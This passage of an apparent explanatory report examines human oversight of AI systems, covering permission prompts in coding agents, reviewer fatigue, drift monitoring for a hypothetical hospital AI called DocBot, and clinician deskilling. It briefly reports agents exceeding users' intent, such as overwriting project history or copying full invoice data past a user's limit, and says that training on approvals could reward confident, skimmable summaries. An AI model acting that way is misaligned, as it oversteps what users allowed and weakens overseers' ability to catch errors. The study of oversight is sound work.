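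Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Reviewers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the misses. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when the dangerous command would appear. If testers who clicked faster had seen more prompts by then, part of the fall would reflect their habit of clicking quickly from the start.

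The testers would also have added very little to the automated check. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. A programmer might look harder at a command that could erase her own company's database. But people who know they are being assessed usually take more care, so it is hard to say whether the study makes human review look worse than it is.

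The study also measured only detection. False overrides matter too, as they do with single decisions, but the article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic had reported in March that the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, so its false alarms were rare.

The check's main weakness in the March tests was that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

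In August the company still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers or patients depend on. This advice is hard to reconcile with the tester study unless the reviewer receives few such requests and has time for each. If a hospital followed the advice by adding an approval prompt for every change to its patient records system, its reviewers could end up like the testers.

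Evidence from real use is consistent with the tester study. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

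### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, because an attentive reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were acceptable. But participants in the tester study approved clearly dangerous commands, which makes inattention a more plausible explanation.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes the agent's goal in words that the user can compare with what she wanted. She also sees it before the work is under way, and she reviews far fewer plans than commands. Similarly, a doctor could decide whether DocBot should change a patient's treatment more easily than she could judge each database entry it makes in the process.

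Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a detection rate. A good plan can also lead to a dangerous command, so approving plans cannot replace checks on the agent's actions.

Experts don't always keep control of the larger decisions either. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain so high a figure. Following the agent may do no harm where several choices are reasonable, but the analyst has still approved a decision she didn't really make.

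Many users also avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let certain commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A company that requires its staff to approve an agent's actions therefore needs to check their settings too, because those settings can let actions run without approval.

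### Do reviewers lose attention or learn?

People might approve more over time because they have become careless, or because they have learned that the agent is usually right. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate these explanations by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The code came as pull requests, proposed changes that a programmer examines before they are added to a program. The study covered 11,429 reviews in open-source projects over seven months of 2025.

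Yu and colleagues grouped the reviews into ten stages according to how many the reviewer had already done. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest stage to 42.4% in the latest. Reviewers also asked for changes half as often and left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

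Reviews also took longer to arrive. The median time from when an agent submitted its code to when a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to requests waiting for someone to open them, so it doesn't show that reviewers read more closely.

The researchers think habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences, fits the evidence best. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' later pull requests were no smaller than their earlier ones, so size does not explain the rise in approvals either.

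However, fewer comments are weak evidence of less careful reading. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would have found less to comment on and more to approve. All four main agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Planting known faults in the code for early and late reviews would better test how carefully people read it.

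Even in the last stage, fewer than half of the reviews ended in approval. Even if their attention slipped, these reviewers were still far more demanding than people clicking through permission prompts.

Anthropic's data from February 2026 are more encouraging about the effect of experience. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic suggests that, with experience, people shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

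If so, they may be focusing their supervision where it matters more. A programmer who lets the agent edit files freely has more attention left to notice when it starts solving the wrong problem. She also sees several steps together, which may reveal a mistake that no single command would.

The figures don't establish this, though. New users can stop an action by refusing a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, so experienced users may not be correcting the agent more often overall. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The article also reports that even experienced users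 let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

People also supervise AI less on complex tasks. On Anthropic's developer platform, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. The company's explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task and that experienced users, who give the AI more freedom, probably take on more of the complex work.

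Interrupting works only if the person notices in time and can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible, so a late interruption is usually good enough in programming. The share could be much higher in a hospital. A doctor can cancel a blood test DocBot has ordered but can't undo an injection a nurse has already given.

### Attention as a limited supply

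Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. In the model, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a person. Her reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when it reaches her:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

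A reviewer's load is the number of actions she has reviewed so far, and her capacity is the number she can review before her attention slips. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a programming agent might take, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. When the guard sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57% of the 83 dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 80 (64%), 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

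The difference arises because the reviewer becomes less reliable as she reviews more actions. Under the formula, her reliability averages just under 65% over 80 reviews but about 48% over 125. If she reviews everything, she sees every dangerous action, but harmless ones take up some of her most reliable reviews and push dangerous ones towards the end of the queue, where she catches only one in five. If the guard lets the 45 lowest-scoring actions run without review, a few dangerous ones get through unseen, but she catches enough more of the others that fewer get through in total.

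Reviewers with a different capacity show the same pattern:

| Reviews before attention slips | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The benefit depends on the guard's ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. If it chose the 80 actions at random, and the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 59% of the dangerous actions would get through by the same formula, compared with about 52% if the reviewer saw everything. A hospital with a guard this poor would do better to send its staff every request, even though they would tire.

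Turan simulated reviewers and did not measure real ones, and he acknowledges that the result follows from his assumption that they tire in this way. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. The simulation has no recovery, so taking a break would not improve a reviewer's performance. The labels for which actions are dangerous are also open to dispute. When Turan had an AI model judge the actions in the role of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, its judgments agreed only moderately across the three roles.

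If attention falls as requests accumulate, every unnecessary request makes reviewers more likely to miss errors in later ones, and an institution can estimate that effect. BetterTogether could plant harmless test errors at different points in a shift and plot how many its doctors catch. It could then set the number of requests from its own results instead of Turan's curve.

People can also fall behind without becoming careless. Waymo's driverless cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff in unusual situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may request confirmation first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited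 for a response.

A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive ten. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Staffing for an average day gives little protection because the same event makes all the cars send requests at once. A hospital could have the same problem if a software fault made DocBot request confirmation on every ward.

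Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. Like Anthropic, it responded by asking people less often. The post is the company's own account and can't show whether the cars will be as safe with fewer confirmations.

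### Changing what people approve

Institutions can also change what approval requests show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that shows the combined effect of an agent's actions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The new screen shows the user's original limit and that the file contains data from the full invoices.

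The researchers split 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's limits.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
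| Exact details, the user's limits and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a benefit of 19.7 points to a harm of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen.

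The better screens also take longer. A hundred decisions would take about 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 minutes with the screen that states the consequence. That screen therefore suits a small number of important requests better than a constant stream. The experiment may also overstate its benefit, because volunteers who see an unsafe request every other time have more reason to stay alert than reviewers who see one a month.

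Hossain and colleagues built an automatic monitor to supply the facts for such a screen and tested it separately. When they let it block actions by itself, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of runs with malicious instructions, down from 43.3%. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. Reviewers who use the screen would depend on the monitor's facts, and the researchers have not yet tested whether people would notice errors in its summary.

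Another approach is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) compared this with case-by-case approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

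People who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action, after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). Their rules were rarely too permissive. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. When asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who judged every action.

Yan's experiment can't explain why they approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in all three groups reported feeling strongly in control, so a company that asked its users whether they felt in charge would have missed the difference. Choosing "ask" also left some people less protected than "never" would have, with no benefit in return. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of those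 actions without blocking any useful work, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it.

Actions counted as overreach in this experiment aren't always harmful. In the group with rules, 31 people received a request to let the AI call the airport and confirm a flight. All of them approved it, and many users would welcome that call. But the group with rules also approved more of the worrying actions, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

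The group with the AI filter provides a small test of Turan's idea. They saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but approved 46% of the overreaching actions, no smaller a share than people who saw every prompt. This doesn't refute his model, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. It suggests, though, that showing fewer prompts won't help when people are willing to approve the ones that remain.

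An institution can avoid some advance approvals by making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it, and the user reviews all the changes together at the end of the session. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer decisions from the user. The user must still approve an agent's access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

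## Does trust follow a system's reliability as it changes?

A doctor who judges DocBot's actions one at a time can stop a bad one without noticing that bad ones have become more common. But if trust in DocBot is to last and still be deserved, it has to fall when the system gets worse and recover when someone repairs it. The argument for correctable AI assumes that this happens through a feedback loop:

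1. DocBot produces a plan and a doctor checks it.
2. The hospital learns what happened to the patient.
3. The hospital records the outcome, what the doctor changed and why.
4. The developer uses these records to repair the system.
5. Doctors and managers adjust their trust to how well DocBot now performs.

### Where the loop breaks

Hospitals often learn patients' outcomes late or never. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about medical AI that makes predictions, points out that verified outcomes can be slow, expensive or impossible to obtain. If DocBot wrongly advises a patient to stop taking a drug, she may feel well for a year, or move away before anything goes wrong.

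Some kinds of drift can't be detected without data on patient outcomes. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a change in the patients (the hospital opens a children's ward), a change in how common a condition is (flu arrives in winter) and concept drift, a change in what the same facts about a patient imply. Suppose a common infection becomes resistant to an antibiotic. DocBot receives data on the same kinds of patients and proposes the same antibiotic, so its inputs and outputs look normal. The hospital can discover the problem only from patients who fail to recover.

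Following up only the plans that doctors flag can also hide a decline in reliability. Suppose DocBot's errors double from 50 to 100 per 1,000 plans, while a doctor who has grown used to good plans catches 30% of errors instead of 60%. She records 30 corrections per 1,000 plans in both periods, but the number of wrong plans that reach patients rises from 20 to 70 per 1,000.

Overrides are also hard to interpret if doctors don't record their reasons. A rise in overrides might mean that DocBot has got worse, that treatment guidelines have changed, or that one bad plan has made a doctor suspicious of all the others. The developer can't tell whether or how to respond.

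If the developer updates the model without notice, the hospital's records mix the results of two systems whose errors may fall on different patients. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a lack of shared information about model components and incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. It also lists the difficulty of detecting drift and of keeping logs when a system runs across many computers. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

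*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the loop could even make a system worse when developers train AI agents on users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success, so training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer finds errors harder to spot. The paper presents this as a risk but does not measure how often it happens.

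People may also fail to adjust their trust. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks a person's trust in an AI alongside an estimate of how much trust the AI deserves, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In one session on a legal scenario, a participant without legal expertise started with a trust score of 0.66, while the AI's score was 0.93. When the researchers degraded the AI, its score fell to 0.73, but the participant's trust did not change. At the next step, the participant's trust rose to 0.88, although the AI had not improved. Over 144 recorded steps, people's trust mostly did not respond when the AI got worse. The sample is small, but a larger experiment with doctors had a similar result.

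### Doctors and a failing AI system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) is a randomised study in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with an on-screen image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

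The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to about 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they must have overridden about 58% of them and were not following the AI blindly. But from the second block on, they did worse with the AI than physicians in the study did without it.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. A physician who had noticed could have got every answer in the last block right by reversing the AI's recommendation.

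Physicians did no better overall when they formed their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. In the last block, the physicians who classified first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

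The researchers' tentative explanation is that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy held steady. The advertised accuracy of 96% may have encouraged this. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and by her reckoning

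P(AI is right | they disagree) = (0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

So she defers to the AI, which would be sensible if the 96% were still true. Once the AI is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 20%, and she should keep her own answer. Forming a view first gives her something to compare with the recommendation, but she still has to decide which to believe, and her figure for the AI is out of date.

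Her disagreements with the AI were a clue. On the same assumptions, she would disagree with it on about a quarter of recordings in the first block and four-fifths in the last. But she could also attribute the increase to harder recordings or her own poor hearing. Seeing the correct diagnoses would have settled the question, but the procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe did not include them.

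The result also suggests that giving reviewers independent information, which seemed to help the child welfare workers and radiologists, is not always enough. These physicians had the recording itself, but nearly half of them had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5. People who interpret heart sounds every day might have kept to their own judgment.

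The setting was also artificial because the physicians had no patient in front of them and no other test results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block harder to interpret. A real system would rarely collapse so quickly, so the decline was probably easier to notice in the experiment than it would be in most real cases, where there might be only a few extra errors in every hundred plans.

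### How many cases does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose DocBot's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, doubling its errors. A doctor who reviews 100 plans a week and catches 60% of the errors will find an average of about three a week before the change and six after. But by chance, she would find six or more in about one week in 12 at 95% accuracy, and three or fewer in about one week in seven at 90%. Even if she keeps count, one week's total is therefore weak evidence of whether DocBot's accuracy has changed.

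Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals use a statistical test to check whether a system's accuracy has fallen too far. The hospital decides how large a fall it can tolerate, compares accuracy before and after deployment, and raises an alarm if the evidence shows that the fall exceeds this limit. It also chooses in advance how often it will accept a false alarm.

For a simple version, suppose BetterTogether already knows that DocBot's accuracy was 95% and wants to detect any fall. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. The standard approximation for the number of cases it needs is

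n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance from case to case. In 150 plans, the hospital would expect seven or eight errors if nothing had changed and 15 if accuracy had fallen to 90%.

All 150 plans need known outcomes. If the hospital ever verifies only one plan in 20, it has to use DocBot for about 3,000 plans before it has enough. A doctor who handles 20 plans a day would take 150 working days, or about seven months, to get through that many. Smaller declines take far longer to detect:

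| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Cases with known outcomes | Plans needed if one in 20 is verified |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44 | 880 |
| 90% | 150 | 3,000 |
| 93% | 820 | 16,400 |
| 94% | 3,100 | 62,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic if the hospital only estimated the original 95% from a sample. It would then need about 340 verified cases from each period to detect the fall to 90%.

A hospital can do this by sampling cases, though no doctor can do it from personal impressions. If BetterTogether uses DocBot for 1,000 plans a week, it could choose 50 of them at random each week and have specialists determine whether each was right, which would give it the 150 cases in three weeks. The sample must be random because patients who complain or return to hospital are more likely than others to have had a bad plan, and a change in how many of them return could look like a change in DocBot.

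Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can still hide a decline in one group of patients. If one patient in 50 is an infant, a random sample of 50 plans a week would include only one infant's plan on average, and the hospital would take nearly three years to check 150. If it checked every infant's plan instead, it would reach 150 in about eight weeks.

Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs a fresh test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, even if DocBot never changes. Statisticians have developed tests for repeated checking that control the overall rate of false alarms, and a hospital that plans to monitor DocBot for years should use one.

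Researchers are also trying to detect declines without waiting for outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement between predictions to detect when a change in the data harms accuracy. It is designed to raise an alarm for these changes and ignore harmless ones. It worked on several medical and image datasets, though how often it detected real declines varied between runs, and its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. No such method can detect pure concept drift, as with the resistant infection, because only the outcomes change. An alarm from D3M would therefore be a good reason for a hospital to verify more cases, but the hospital couldn't stop verifying cases just because there was no alarm.

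Noticing a decline is therefore a separate job from correcting a plan. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term "systemic oversight" for looking for drift across many cases and having the system retrained. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. If the sample shows a decline, BetterTogether can order doctors to review more plans or suspend DocBot for some patients. Its reliance on DocBot then follows DocBot's measured accuracy, even if the doctors feel much the same about it.

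### Do reviewers lose the skill to correct?

A hospital that suspends an AI system needs people who can still do the work without it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

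The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) examined four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after its introduction.

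The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the tool. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

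The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations before the tool arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without the tool. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

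The study's results from days when the tool was on give more reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on those days, which was also below the original 28.4%. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this apparent benefit may come from doctors doing worse when the tool is off. But detection would also have fallen both with and without the tool if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

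*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

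| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI differed significantly before and after using the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

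The two studies' results could differ because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Doctors who expect the tool back tomorrow may look less carefully today, then recover once they know it isn't coming back. Such a lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it could still harm patients if BetterTogether had to switch DocBot off without warning.

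Other studies of colonoscopy are mixed. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal Endoscopy, discusses a Japanese study in which doctors' detection without AI continued to improve over three years. But the letter also notes that examinations without AI in that study found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it, and suggests that the tool may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved beginners' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

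Limited evidence suggests that AI erodes medical skill, and it comes mostly from one task, in which doctors can still see everything the tool analyzes. People who supervise an AI agent and no longer do the underlying work get even less practice, but nobody has yet followed them long enough to measure the effect.

### Can practice keep the skill alive?

Mitchell and colleagues don't think the decline is inevitable. They propose that organisations combine several kinds of support:

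- reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work;
- they record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- managers plant known errors in the agent's output, and arrange a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them;
- managers track how long reviews take and how often reviewers override the agent, and re-examine a selection of past decisions;
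- the person who reviews an output is not someone who benefits from its approval.

Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on AI agents. The heart-sound experiment gives reason for caution about the second proposal, because recording a view first did not help physicians catch errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this step might still help preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look good on whatever managers measure.

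Planted errors also let the hospital correct for the misleading log described earlier, in which the doctor recorded 30 corrections per 1,000 plans both before and after DocBot got worse. If she catches only 18 of 60 planted errors, her detection rate is about 30%, and the hospital can estimate that DocBot is making 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 errors per 1,000 plans. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than DocBot's own, the hospital will overestimate her detection rate and underestimate the number of real errors.

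The most direct way to counter the loss of skill is to practise without the system. *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026), an essay on AI stethoscopes, suggests a less demanding version in which doctors keep the AI but compare its interpretation with what they hear. The Polish study raises a difficulty for both ideas, because its doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the tool after it arrived. If their skill really declined, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

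Practice may work better when people learn how well they did. Zhou's unit at Stanford reports each doctor's detection rates and inspection times and works with those whose detection rates are low. BetterTogether could ask its doctors to write plans for old cases whose outcomes it knows. The doctors would get the right answer at once, and no patient would lose the benefit of DocBot while they practised. Managers could also use the results to judge whether the doctors were ready to take over if the hospital had to switch DocBot off.

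## Does the presence of a human reviewer raise trust even when it adds no safety?

Patients would see none of those results and would know only that a doctor signs DocBot's plans. The In-Mind article compares BetterTogether with an imaginary rival called AutoMedica, where the plans go straight to patients, and asks readers which hospital they would trust more. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and much weaker evidence that the human makes it safer. If BetterTogether's doctors catch few errors, its patients could be no safer than AutoMedica's and still trust their hospital more.

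### Users who can change the output

The best-known evidence comes from people who use a system themselves. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants were told that a statistical model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Before starting, they chose between the model's forecasts and their own, knowing that accurate forecasts would earn them a bonus.

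In an experiment with 816 people, 47% of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it. The share was 71% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71% among those limited to five, and 68% among those limited to two. Chance could easily explain the differences between the three groups that could make adjustments.

A limit of two percentiles gives people very little control. Even someone who moved every forecast in the right direction could reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. People who had this limit and chose the model moved its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control.

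People benefited from relying on the model in this experiment because it forecast better than they did. People who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses, mainly because more of them used it. But the ability to make token adjustments might make a bad model just as attractive, and people would then make worse decisions by relying on it.

In a third experiment, people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose it again. This is some evidence that the effect lasts after people see the model make mistakes, but the experiment covered only a single online session with little at stake.

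Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic test with a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. Of the participants who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. This confirms that some control makes people more willing to use a model, but not that the amount of control hardly matters, because participants faced only one limit when they made this choice.

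The researchers also showed some participants graphs of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other facts. About 64% of them chose the model, compared with 60% of those who saw no graphs, a difference that could be due to chance. In this experiment, the power to correct the model increased people's willingness to use it more than interpretability did.

Neither experiment isolates how the corrections affected accuracy, because people who rejected the model had to work without it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) avoided this problem by giving everyone a recommendation. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, did the same forecasting task about American students. They chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendations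 unchanged, while the other could change them.

People chose the model 73% of the time when they could change its recommendations and 66% of the time when they could not. Being able to make changes also made people more confident in their forecasts but slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who could not make changes.

Participants also helped least when the recommendations were most wrong. They changed 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it by less. This may be because the student profiles that misled the model also misled the participants. Participants had no other information about the students and no feedback on their accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who have both. Most participants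 still thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions.

### What the public prefers

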